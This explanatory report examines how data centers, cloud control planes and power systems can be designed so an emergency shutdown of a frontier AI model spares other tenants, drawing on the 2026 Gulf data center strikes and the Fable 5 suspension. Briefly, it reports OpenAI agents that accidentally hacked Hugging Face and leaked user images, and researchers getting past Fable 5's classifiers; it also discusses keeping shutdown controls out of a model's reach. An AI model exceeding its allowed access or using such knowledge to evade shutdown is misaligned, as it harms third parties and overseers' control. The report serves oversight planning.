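# Designing compute infrastructure so that emergency AI shutdown can be proportionate

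## Why shutting down AI on shared infrastructure can harm everyone else on it

In an emergency AI shutdown, a developer, host or government abruptly stops an AI system because letting it run looks too dangerous. Debate about these shutdowns centers on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time and the systems that companies build on them. These models run in data centers, some of which also hold the computers of banks, hospitals, payment firms and ministries. If the only available way to stop a model is to shut down the whole data center, those computers stop too.

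*Collateral disruption* is loss of service to people and organizations that are not the target of a shutdown. It matters most for critical services such as hospitals, power, payments and emergency calls, whose loss quickly endangers life, safety or the working of society. The amount of disruption depends heavily on decisions engineers and landlords made years earlier about which computers share a building and how small a part of it an operator can turn off.

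### What a cloud is made of

A data center is a building full of servers, which stand in racks arranged in halls. The halls usually share electricity feeds, backup generators, cooling equipment and network lines, so they tend to fail together. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, as saying that losing some of the chillers can put a whole facility offline.

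A cloud company owns or leases such buildings and rents out computing by the hour. Each customer, called a tenant, shares machines, a building or a network with other tenants and usually doesn't know who they are. Many tenants have customers of their own. A clinic may buy its records software from a firm that rents a database from a second firm, which rents its servers from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The clinic then depends on AWS but has no contract with it.

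AWS groups its data centers into regions, of which it had 39 in March 2026 (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Each region has at least three availability zones, all within 100 kilometers of one another. Amazon's *AWS launches region in the Middle East* describes a zone as one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and physical security, far enough from other zones that one fire or flood should not reach two. A tenant can keep its software running through the loss of a building by running copies in several zones.

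The control plane is the management software that starts, stops, authorizes and connects workloads across the cloud. When it fails, servers that are already running can often carry on for a while, but nobody can start new ones or reroute traffic to them. The control plane is the natural tool for shutting down one tenant without affecting the rest, but every tenant also needs it.

AI uses this machinery for training and for inference. Training produces a model, and it occupies thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, linked by a fast network into a cluster so that they can all work on one task. A large training cluster often fills whole halls or buildings. Training can stop at short notice without cutting off any user, since engineers save the half-trained model at intervals and can resume from the last copy. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests or take actions.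 One copy needs far fewer chips, so a company runs many copies at once, in several regions and sometimes on several companies' clouds, often close to the ordinary business software that calls on them. Stopping a training run therefore tends to involve one large cluster with few neighbors, while stopping inference means finding many scattered copies, a good number of which run alongside other software.

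### The loss of shared sites in the Gulf, March 2026

The clearest recent record of shared sites going offline comes from wartime attacks on AWS facilities. From 1 March 2026, Iranian drones directly struck two in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it too. The attacks were not attempts to shut down an AI system, so they show only what happens to tenants when a shared site is lost.

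IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026) archives the status updates AWS posted during the incident. At about 4:30 p.m. UAE time, objects hit a data center in one of the region's three zones and started a fire. The fire department cut the power, including the generators, and AWS had to wait for permission to turn it back on. For about the next seventeen hours, the design mostly worked. AWS steered traffic to the other zones, its main storage service, S3, kept running, and the company reported no effect on customers who ran their applications across several zones.

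Even then, requests for network addresses failed for hours in the healthy zones, and displaced customers requested so many replacement machines that those zones became slow to supply them. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes other firms' data, told users in the UAE in a status notice, *AWS* (2026), that they might be unable to sign in or run queries. It posted the notice about an hour after the first strike, when only one zone was down.

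On the morning of 2 March, a second UAE zone lost power. AWS had built S3 to survive the total loss of one zone. With two zones down, according to messages on IsDown, customers saw high failure rates when storing and retrieving data, and nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region. The web console and command-line tools for managing servers also broke down. Existing servers in the third zone, which no drone had hit, kept running, but some services there degraded because they depended on the other two zones.

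*War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the failure of backup to simultaneous strikes, but according to AWS's own messages, the two UAE zones failed seventeen hours apart. Even that was too little time for many tenants to get out. AWS's advice during those hours included moving to another zone in the same region, so some tenants may have moved into the zone that failed next. Backup across zones assumes that zones fail for unrelated reasons. A war breaks that assumption, and so would an order to switch off every building in a region where a given model runs.

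Tenants' own notices are the best evidence of who was harmed, because they include the cause. EnterpriseAM's *Dubai’s data center outage exposes vulnerable region ecosystem* reports that the outlet's own site, which ran on AWS in the UAE, was down for more than a day. The harm also reached Pakistan, where the payment app SadaPay went down for several days after a further strike in Bahrain later in March, according to HUM News English's *Bahrain strike disrupts AWS, SadaPay restores services after days-long outage* (2026).

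The evidence on banks is weaker. IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* reports that Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank lost its mobile app and contact center and sent customers to its branches for urgent business, and that the payment firms Alaan and Hubpay reported outages. But The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* said it was unclear whether damage at AWS had caused the banks' problems. Kalia and Soni, reporting for Reuters, cited one person with direct knowledge who said that financial institutions on AWS were affected. Chan judged the disruption localized and limited compared with the worldwide outages that AWS software faults have caused, which seems right on a world scale but would not have helped customers in Dubai. These accounts mostly name services in finance, commerce and media, so they are a poor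 guide to how a hospital would be affected.

On 2 March AWS expected repairs to take at least a day, but by 30 April it expected them to take several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported 37 services still on the UAE disruption list. By then, the loss of a second zone had taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain had exceeded what the region's backup design could withstand.

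Most customers had moved by then, using backups or data they could still reach, but those without a copy elsewhere could not. In its notice *Impaired Cluster Operations*, the database company MongoDB told customers that their Bahrain workloads could neither run nor migrate. Christian adds that some government agencies, banks and healthcare providers must by law keep their data inside the country, so they could not move to a working region in Europe.

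An AI shutdown would be milder than this in most respects. An orderly power-off leaves the disks intact, and the people who ordered it can reverse it and may be able to warn tenants first. The permanent loss of data is therefore a poor guide to what a shutdown would do. The first afternoon in the UAE is a closer parallel, though still a loose one because the building was also on fire. A public authority cut power to the whole building for a sound safety reason, and everything inside stayed off until the authority gave permission to restart.

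### Needed, least harmful, not excessive

Shutting down an AI may be the right decision even if it also takes down a payment system. Most legal and ethical traditions have some version of three tests for judging this: whether the action is needed at all, whether a less harmful one would also work, and whether the remaining harm is excessive for the danger averted. The third test is proportionality in the narrow sense, and each body of law defines it in its own terms.

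Suppose a frontier model runs in one hall of a four-hall building, and its operator has good reason to think it is breaking into other companies' networks. The other three halls hold a hospital group's records and the systems of a payment processor and a few thousand small firms. Whether anyone needs to stop the model depends mostly on how strong the evidence is, how bad the harm would be and how long it is safe to wait, and hardly at all on the building.

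The answer to the second question, whether a less harmful way exists, depends mostly on how the building was designed. If the hall has its own power switch, or the control plane can reliably stop that one tenant, cutting off the whole building fails the test. If neither exists, cutting off the whole building passes as necessary, but only because nobody installed an alternative. The decision then depends entirely on the third question, which weighs the shutdown against harm to other tenants, such as a hospital.

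Suppose the model will do 100 arbitrary units of harm if the alarm is right and nobody stops it, and that shutting down the whole building does 20 units of harm to the neighbors. Weighing only these expected harms, the shutdown is worth making only if the chance that the alarm is right is above 20 percent. If a hall-level switch reduces the harm to the neighbors to 1 unit, the threshold drops to about 1 percent. Courts don't calculate this way, and the example leaves out the developer and its users, who would be harmed by false alarms. Still, it seems right that a finer switch lets someone act earlier and on weaker evidence, which may be all the evidence available in an emergency.

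A switch that cuts only one hall still has to be reliable. If the alarm is as likely to be right as wrong, a whole-building cut that never fails averts an expected 50 units of harm and causes 20. A hall switch that works nine times in ten averts 45 and causes 1, so it is clearly better. If it works only half the time, it averts 25 and is worse than the whole-building cut, unless there is time to try it first and cut the building if it fails.

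These problems are hard to fix once an emergency has begun. Rewiring a data hall takes longer than an afternoon, and moving other customers out is slow even for experts. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), a status log from a company whose software manages traffic between programs, shows its engineers still restoring services in another region more than fifteen hours after the second UAE zone failed. By then, they had restored a read-only control plane. A hospital needs a way to keep working when its host is cut off, and this fallback is unlikely to be ready in time unless someone has already set it up and tested it.

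The same problem has already come up in war. *Clouds of war* (2026), an analysis from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns that when military and civilian workloads share a data center, a strike on it also disrupts civilian life. It raises the question of whether states should have to keep the two physically apart. The law of war is a separate matter, but the engineering question is much the same for frontier AI and the other workloads that share its infrastructure.

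### Two remedies

Separating frontier AI from critical services changes who a shutdown affects. Physical separation puts frontier AI in different racks, halls, buildings or sites from critical services. Logical separation leaves them on shared premises or equipment and keeps them apart through software, network and access rules. Shutdown granularity is how small a unit an operator can stop without stopping others. These units, or shutdown levels, range from a single account, model or job through the cluster, rack and hall up to the building and the site.

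Physical separation still protects the neighbors when only crude shutdown methods are left. If the hospital's records are in another building, on separate power and network lines, someone can cut off the AI building without first trusting any software inside it. However, separation is expensive to add to buildings that are already full, and it doesn't protect a critical service that relies on the AI model itself. It also doesn't protect AI customers from a shutdown aimed at one of them, because a building that holds only AI may host dozens of developers, and a switch for the whole building stops them all.

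Granular shutdown controls deal with that last case, and operators can add some of them to mixed buildings without moving anyone out. But these controls have to be working when they are needed, and many of the finest ones are software. In the UAE, the customers' console and command-line tools failed along with the second zone. AWS's internal controls may have fared better, but a plan to stop one account through a control plane works only if the control plane is running and the system being stopped can't interfere with it.

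Each remedy can also undo the other if engineers design them separately. Suppose an AI-only building shares a control plane with the building that houses a hospital's servers. Although the buildings have separate power, an operator who has to take down that control plane to stop the AI will leave the hospital unable to start a server.

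## Stopping one account, model or cluster through software

Most of the more targeted ways to stop an AI system are commands in management software. An engineer can revoke one customer's access, take a single model out of service, cancel a training job, shut down the machines it runs on, or disconnect a cluster from the network, all without stopping the rest of the data center. These actions are listed roughly from narrowest to broadest, but withdrawing one popular model may affect far more people than disconnecting a cluster that is still training its successor.

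### Accounts and keys

A person using a chatbot logs in to an account. A program using the same model sends a key, a long secret string, with each request to identify the customer for access and billing. The company serving the model can suspend an account or a key, usually within seconds or minutes, although an answer already under way may finish first. Businesses that buy access can often suspend their own staff's access too. When the coding service GitHub added Anthropic's AI model Claude Fable 5 to its Copilot assistant, it left the model off by default for business customers, so employees could use it only after an administrator switched it on (GitHub, 2026).

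Suspending a key stops only what depends on that key, but a software firm may serve all of its customers through a single key. The company can undo the suspension by reactivating the key or issuing a new one.

Knowing whose access to suspend is harder, because it takes records that link the harm to an account. According to GitHub, Anthropic kept prompts and answers from Fable 5 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but kept none from its other models on Copilot. Even a developer investigating its own systems can take a long time to work out what happened. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Two months later, the company was still working out everything the agents had done, according to two people briefed on the matter who were cited in *Exclusive-OpenAI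 works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026). It had just announced that the agents had also leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. A narrow stop based on what OpenAI knew in July might have missed activity it had not yet discovered.

Suspending accounts also does little good if the fault lies in the model and any customer could set it off.

### One model

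To withdraw a model, the developer and every cloud company that sells access to it stop offering it. Their servers then refuse requests for that model or send them to another model. Every product feature that depends on the withdrawn model stops or changes, wherever its users are, while the developer's other models keep working. Restoring the model is quick if its files are still on the servers.

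Whoever stops a model through software needs a complete list of where it is available and the names it goes by. After Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised customers to check their own systems for aliases, routing rules and fallback settings that might still point to either model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*).

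A model can keep running after a company starts refusing customers' requests to use it. It may still be loaded on the chips, and work inside the company may not pass through the same checks as work for customers. Refusing requests may be enough if the worry is that outsiders will misuse the model, but if the worry is what the model itself is doing, someone also has to end the running copies. A developer that has published a model's files can't withdraw the copies other people run.

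A control at this level can also activate by mistake. On 17 July 2026, Fable 5 was unavailable for about 1.2 hours because Anthropic's systems wrongly required users to have usage credits, according to IsDown's *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026).

### Training jobs, machines and networks

A scheduler is software that assigns chips to jobs. An engineer at the developer can use it to cancel a training job, often within seconds, if they know which job is producing the worrying model. Cancelling a job on a false alarm does fairly little harm, since it cuts off no users and loses only the work done since the last saved copy.

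Canceling the job may not be enough. Large jobs crash often, so operators set up software to relaunch them, and the engineer has to turn that off too. In some training, the model practices tasks with tools such as a web browser. These tools may run on other machines and need to be stopped separately. Stopping the training does not affect earlier copies of the model that already answer customers' requests.

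The next level below the job is the machine it runs on. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, and several can share one physical server, called the host. The customer renting a virtual machine can shut it down, and the cloud company can do so without the customer's agreement. An orderly shutdown typically takes minutes, while a forced one is faster but loses any data held only in memory. Shutting down a virtual machine stops everything running on it, and shutting down the host stops every virtual machine on it, including those of other customers. The risk to other customers is smaller for frontier AI, because a developer usually rents its large AI servers whole.

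Whoever shuts down the machines has to know which ones hold the model and needs a working control plane. They also have to disable any software that automatically replaces stopped machines, a common cloud feature that would otherwise undo the shutdown. Restarting means loading the model again, and the cloud company may have rented the machines to another customer in the meantime.

The broadest of these measures is disconnecting a cluster's networks. A cluster usually has two, one linking it to storage, the developer's offices and the internet, and a much faster one linking its chips to each other. The operator of the network equipment, generally the cloud company or a developer with its own data center, can disconnect either within seconds or minutes. Disconnecting the external network isolates the model but leaves it running, which can preserve evidence for investigators. A large training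 job halts if the network between chips is disconnected, because the chips can no longer exchange results, but a model that fits on a single server may keep running there.

Either cut affects every job on the cluster and may also affect neighboring systems whose traffic passes through the same equipment. The operator therefore needs an accurate map of what is connected to what. If the map omits a connection, the cut can leave the cluster only partly isolated or take down an unrelated service. The operator also needs a separate management connection, because otherwise the cut may lock out the engineers who have to reverse it.

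If the software behind these measures fails, the alternative is to cut the electricity or disable the chips.

### What a cloud provider can see

A government that wants to stop a model may turn to its developer or to the cloud company that hosts it. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed that cloud companies keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforce the rules, for instance by cutting off unlicensed developers or disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm.

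Enforcement of that kind depends on what the cloud company can observe. It already has billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware. Heim and colleagues argued that it could probably use these to tell whether a large workload was training or inference and how much computing it had used. It could not tell what data a model was learning from, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. The researchers hoped that further work on confidential computing would let customers prove such facts without revealing other sensitive information.

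Billing and hardware data are also unlikely to identify which model is running. If a government orders a cloud company to stop one model on machines that a developer rents, the company can ask the developer which machines to shut down, or it can shut them all down. The developer can usually act more narrowly because it knows which models it put on which machines. But the cloud company can still act when the developer refuses, can't be reached or has lost control of its own systems.

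Things are different when the cloud company itself sells access to the model. Heim and colleagues' definition of a compute provider excludes such services, which have since become an important way to reach frontier models. AWS (2026) offered Fable 5 through Amazon Bedrock, its service for using models from many developers, and through Claude Platform on AWS. Each Bedrock request specifies a model, so AWS can withdraw one model and leave the others running.

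Hosting and management arrangements vary between clouds. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's announcement of a later model, lists one version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, while Anthropic hosts the model on Microsoft's Foundry service. Withdrawing a model completely can therefore require action by several companies, and a withdrawal plan has to record who controls each access route.

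A cloud company can also suspend a customer's whole account, even if it knows almost nothing about the customer's workloads. In May 2026, an automated process at Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the account of Railway, a company that runs other firms' software. Google did not warn Railway, a customer that says it spends about $2 million a month, according to The Stack's *Google Cloud goes rogue again*. Google restored the account within seven minutes of Railway's emergency request, webhosting.today (2026) reported, but Railway took about eight hours to get its services working again.

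The software Railway ran on AWS and its own machines kept running during the suspension, but customers lost access to it because Google hosted part of Railway's network (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026, *Railway GCP Account Suspension Incident Report*). Saved routes to those machines kept traffic moving for a while, and the outage spread as the routes expired. Customers also couldn't reach their database backups because the tools for accessing them were down. Spreading software across zones and regions doesn't protect against an account suspension, since one account covers them all (InfoQ, 2026).

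Suspending a single cloud account can therefore have wide effects. If the account belonged to an AI developer, suspending it would stop all the models the developer runs there, and perhaps also the logs and monitoring tools that investigators would need. Railway's case also shows that service can take a long time to recover after a suspension is reversed. *Google suspended SSLMate's cloud account again*, published on agwa.name, describes a similar delay for a smaller customer. Google sent emails saying that SSLMate's projects were back, but it took another seven hours before everything worked.

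Deletion is worse than either of these suspensions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how members of UniSuper, a large Australian pension fund, could not log in. An emergency control should suspend systems and leave deletion to a separate, slower decision.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest test so far of withdrawing a frontier model came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, went to a few trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

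Researchers at Amazon then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon took its findings to the government on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). How dangerous this was remains in dispute. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that weaker models found the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift its restrictions, Freifeld reported for Reuters. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the US export-control bureau, told Congress that the government had evaluated the risks itself, S&P Global (2026) reported.

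A source on Anthropic's side told Axios that the government phoned the company at 1 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. The models stayed up. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a written directive at 5:21 p.m.

The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or transferring them to any "foreign person" anywhere (Bloomberg, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic.

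Its legal basis was new and shaky. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had long held that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog raised much the same doubt. Anthropic still complied for every customer that same evening.

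At 8:50 p.m., Anthropic posted a notice that it had suspended access to both models, which is preserved in IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice that Anthropic had asked it to revoke both models for all users in all regions, which is copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Axios reported that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

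That is roughly four and a half hours from the letter to a worldwide stop, including some time spent arguing with officials. Anthropic's other models stayed up throughout, and AWS told customers that they could keep using every other model on Bedrock. The shutdown disrupted far less than losing a building would have, and AWS carried out its part at Anthropic's request, without receiving an order itself. It was also an easy test, because the developer complied, the control planes worked, and nobody suggested that the model was trying to stay online.

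### Why Anthropic made no narrower cut

Lutnick warned that the models might reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, Freifeld reported. The government chose to apply its order to every foreign national in the world. The cut went further and covered everyone because, Anthropic said, the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time.

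The company was contesting the order and had an interest in stressing the disruption it caused, but the explanation is believable. An internet address suggests where a user is and a payment card suggests where they bank, but neither shows citizenship. The order covered a French engineer in Chicago as well as one in Paris. Anthropic had recently changed its privacy policy so that it could ask some users for a government ID, but that was unlikely to bring the model back, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. A driver's license, one of the documents Anthropic would accept, doesn't generally prove citizenship.

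Checking its own subscribers would also have missed everyone who reached Fable 5 through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig notes that requests come from internal tools, autonomous agents and other systems that pass prompts along. GitHub, for example, would have had to vouch for the nationality of anyone using the model in Copilot.

Perhaps Anthropic could have kept serving a few organizations that already screen staff by citizenship. It didn't mention that option in either of its two statements, and it had only an evening to arrange it. It's also unclear whether officials wanted a narrower shutdown, since they had asked by phone for both models to be taken offline completely.

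This supports only a limited conclusion. An order can be carried out narrowly only if a control that sorts users or workloads by the order's criterion exists beforehand. Anthropic and AWS could stop two models without stopping the others because their systems already distinguished between models. Those systems could not sort people by nationality, so an order about nationality cut off everyone's access to both models.

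### How access came back and what customers lost

The government first loosened the restrictions on 26 June. In a letter described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick exempted Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign staff and for organizations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. The exemption made checking easier because Anthropic now had to know only which organization a user belonged to, not each employee's citizenship.

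The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July. Anthropic promised to restore it on the major cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) reports that it was working on AWS on 1 July.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier that targets the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks that technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Opus 4.8. This is narrower than any of the shutdown levels, because it stops one kind of request and leaves the account and the model running. It might have been the proportionate response on 12 June, but Anthropic had to train it after the order. The new classifier also flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did, and some users complained about this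 within days, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

For most customers, the suspension probably meant lower quality. GitHub still offered Opus 4.8 and other Claude models in Copilot. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) records that Notion, which makes software for notes and team projects, switched customers' automated agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 and closed the incident after 18 days and 19 hours. Switching still took work, and Greenberg Traurig warned companies to check first whether their contracts, data rules or testing requirements allowed the substitute.

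Some customers described much worse harm. Legion, a US company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June and called its loss "immediate, irreparable and existential," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). It argued that its field was so competitive that it could never recover the ground it lost while the model was unavailable. Legion made these claims to persuade a court to lift the order, and it could still have used Anthropic's other models. Some of its developers are Canadians working from Canada, who would have lost access to Fable 5 even if Anthropic could have checked every user's nationality.

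## Cutting power and disabling chips

An operator can cut a model's electricity even if the management software has failed or the developer refuses to help. No command sent over a network can close a breaker that someone has opened and locked by hand. But a breaker cuts off everything wired to it, not just one account or model, and the breakers nearest the grid usually serve the most tenants.

### From the grid connection to the rack

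A large data center usually takes its power from transmission lines, at 100,000 volts or more. A substation on or beside the site lowers the voltage, and heavy breakers split the supply among the buildings. Inside each building, more transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which switches to stored energy if the supply falters. From there it goes to distribution units, which divide it into circuits for the rows of racks.

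Power can be cut at each of these stages. The utility can open the breakers at the grid connection, which removes outside power from the whole site. The site's operator can cut one building at its main breakers, or one hall if the designers gave that hall its own. The operator can also cut a smaller block by switching off the output of a single UPS. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, an incident review by the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, puts a typical centralized UPS at 2 to 5 megawatts (MW). A recent AI rack draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so switching off one such UPS would stop about 17 to 42 racks.

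Operators usually feed important racks from two independent circuits, either of which can carry the load alone, so cutting power to them requires opening the breakers on both. Whoever does this also needs an up-to-date record of which circuits feed which customers.

Remote switching is the quickest way to turn off a single rack. Many racks have power strips with outlets that an engineer can turn off over a network. Most servers also contain a small separate computer, the management controller, that can turn the main machine off even when its operating system has crashed. High-power AI racks often have built-in power shelves instead of strips, with controllers that can also turn off the power remotely. Switching off takes seconds and loses whatever is in memory, but leaves stored files mostly intact. Because remote switching still relies on software, it needs its own network and passwords,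 out of reach of the model and any account the model can use.

Many halls also have an emergency power-off system, usually a covered button near an exit. Pressing it cuts all power to the computers in the room, including from the UPS, and in most designs it stops the cooling too. It is meant to protect people from fire and electric shock. Its wires run straight to the breakers, so a broken control plane can't block it. But it shuts down every tenant's computers without an orderly shutdown, and staff may need hours to inspect and restart the equipment. Accidental presses have caused outages, and some operators omit the button where the electrical code allows.

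### Why a cut at the grid may not stop the model

Cutting the grid connection is probably the easiest power cut for a government to order, because the utility can do it without entering the site. But it may not stop any chips on its own, because backup equipment would supply power as it does in a blackout.

Shalin Savalia, an engineer who works on data center power systems at AWS, describes how a data center switches to backup power in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*. A switch operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, the batteries take over, the generators receive a signal to start, and the facility keeps computing. The batteries only have to last until the generators are running, and the generators can run for as long as they have fuel, often a day or more without a delivery. Some sites use a heavy flywheel instead of batteries to carry the load while a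 diesel engine starts.

To shut down such a site, someone has to disconnect the generators or keep them from starting, and also switch off the UPS output. That generally takes the operator's cooperation or physical access. A site that generates all its own power from gas turbines has no grid supply to cut.

Backup power can also protect neighboring halls. If each hall has its own generators, the operator can disable those that supply the AI halls and leave the hospital's generators ready to run. If all the halls share one bank of generators, the operator has to isolate the AI halls at breakers further inside the building.

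Halls may also share cooling. A breaker that feeds an AI hall may also feed pumps that cool the hall next door. If operators open that breaker, the neighboring servers would keep running on their own supply and overheat within a few minutes. In a safe procedure, operators therefore turn off the AI racks first and leave the cooling on until someone has checked what else depends on it. For the same reason, turning off the cooling is a poor way to stop an AI cluster. The chips would slow down and eventually shut themselves off, but every other computer on the same water loop might do the same.

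### What a sudden cut does to the grid

Power stations have to match demand from moment to moment. If a very large customer suddenly stops drawing power, the generators briefly produce too much, and the voltage and frequency of the alternating current rise. If they rise too far, they can damage equipment or cause further disconnections.

The best-documented case happened on 10 July 2024. A lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line, and automatic equipment tried several times to put the line back in service. Nearby voltage dipped six times in 82 seconds, each time for less than a tenth of a second. According to NERC, data centers moved about 1,500 MW of load to backup power, and utility equipment disconnected none of it. NERC's review gives the location only as the Eastern Interconnection, which covers most of eastern North America. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states,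 places the event in the territory of Dominion, the utility that serves much of Northern Virginia.

Most of the lasting loss came from controls that many of the data centers used to count voltage dips. After three dips within about a minute, the controls moved a site to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. On the third dip, about 1,260 MW of load left the grid, and it stayed off for hours. Frequency rose from 60 to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage reached 7 percent above its nominal level, and operators had to switch off equipment that was supporting it. NERC judged that neither rise threatened reliability, but warned that larger losses of load could.

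A larger loss followed two years later, on 22 July 2026, when another line failed in Northern Virginia and 2,970 MW of data center load moved to backup. That raised the voltage, which caused a second group of data centers, drawing 1,099 MW, to disconnect. PJM's total demand fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW. Its operators brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes, and the grid had no significant reliability problems.

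The second wave shows that one group of data centers can cause others to leave the grid by disconnecting from it. If a government cut several gigawatts of AI load in one region at once, unrelated data centers nearby, including some that host critical services, might switch to their generators. Most would probably keep working, but they would have lost a layer of protection. The comparison is imperfect, since an ordered cut would not begin with a damaged line. PJM could also almost certainly absorb the loss of a single 100 MW site, which is about a thirtieth of the size of the first wave.

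A gradual reduction avoids much of the problem. An operator who can still control the cluster can stop jobs in batches, let demand fall at a rate agreed with the grid operator, and open the breakers last. At 10 MW a minute, a 60 MW cluster would take six minutes to power down. Restarting it needs the same care, because a large load that returns without warning also unbalances the grid.

Grid authorities have started to collect the information such a plan needs. On 4 May 2026, NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) set out seven "essential actions" for utilities and grid operators to take on data centers and similar loads. Planners should ask each site how fast its demand can fall and rise, what backup generation it has, and whether it is used for AI training, inference or ordinary computing. Grid operators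 should set up direct communication with the sites and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency. Recipients had to report back on these actions but did not have to carry them out.

In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, ordered NERC to submit a first set of binding standards for large computing loads by the end of the year. NERC (2026) released drafts for comment in August, covering connection studies, operating data and communications, and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the standards had passed their final ballot and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100,000 volts or more. According to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*,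 NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

PJM (2026) proposes requiring data centers of 50 MW or more to stay connected through brief disturbances. The rule would take effect on 16 January 2027, and existing sites would have a year to comply. NERC's version should follow in 2027. These rules aim to prevent accidental disconnections, not deliberate shutdowns, but the data on ramp rates and the direct lines to data centers would also be useful in an AI emergency.

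### Texas requires the switch before connection

Under Texas Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, large electricity customers can join the grid only if equipment is in place to cut off their power. The law is meant to protect the power supply, but it is the nearest working precedent for requiring an off-switch in advance.

The central provision, in the Texas Utilities Code's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2026), requires a utility that serves a customer at transmission voltage to develop a protocol for reducing that customer's load during "firm load shed", the forced outages that grid operators use to prevent a wider collapse. Any equipment needed for this must be in place before the customer connects. The duty covers non-critical loads connected after 31 December 2025, according to Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation*.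 Pillsbury (2025), another law firm, lists critical industrial and natural gas facilities as exempt.

The 75 MW threshold that often appears in summaries of the law is the minimum size for a separate program in which customers agree to reduce demand when given at least 24 hours' notice, as Foley & Lardner's *Senate Bill 6 Positions Texas to Better Manage Large Electrical Loads* explains. Utility Dive describes that program as voluntary and the cuts during firm load shed as mandatory.

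Inside Climate News' *Texas Grid Operators and Regulators Iron Out New Rules for Data Centers* reports that people call the remote disconnection power a "kill switch". It would be a crude way to shut down AI. Another part of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* lets the grid operator tell a large customer to either run its backup generators or reduce its load. Both choices relieve the grid, but a data center that switched to its generators could keep every chip running.

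The Texas switch also cuts off whole customers. Exemptions depend on the type of facility connected, so a data center that holds a hospital's records would not be exempt as a hospital. The utility would probably cut it off along with the rest unless it was listed on a register of critical electricity users. Regulators haven't shown much interest in selective cuts either. In an August 2026 case about two loads beside the same wind project, they concluded that leaving one online while the other was off would undermine the law's goal of freeing up generation in an emergency, Utility Dive reported. That reasoning makes sense when the aim is to save megawatts, but in an AI emergency the aim would be to stop one load and spare the other.

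### Lowering power job by job

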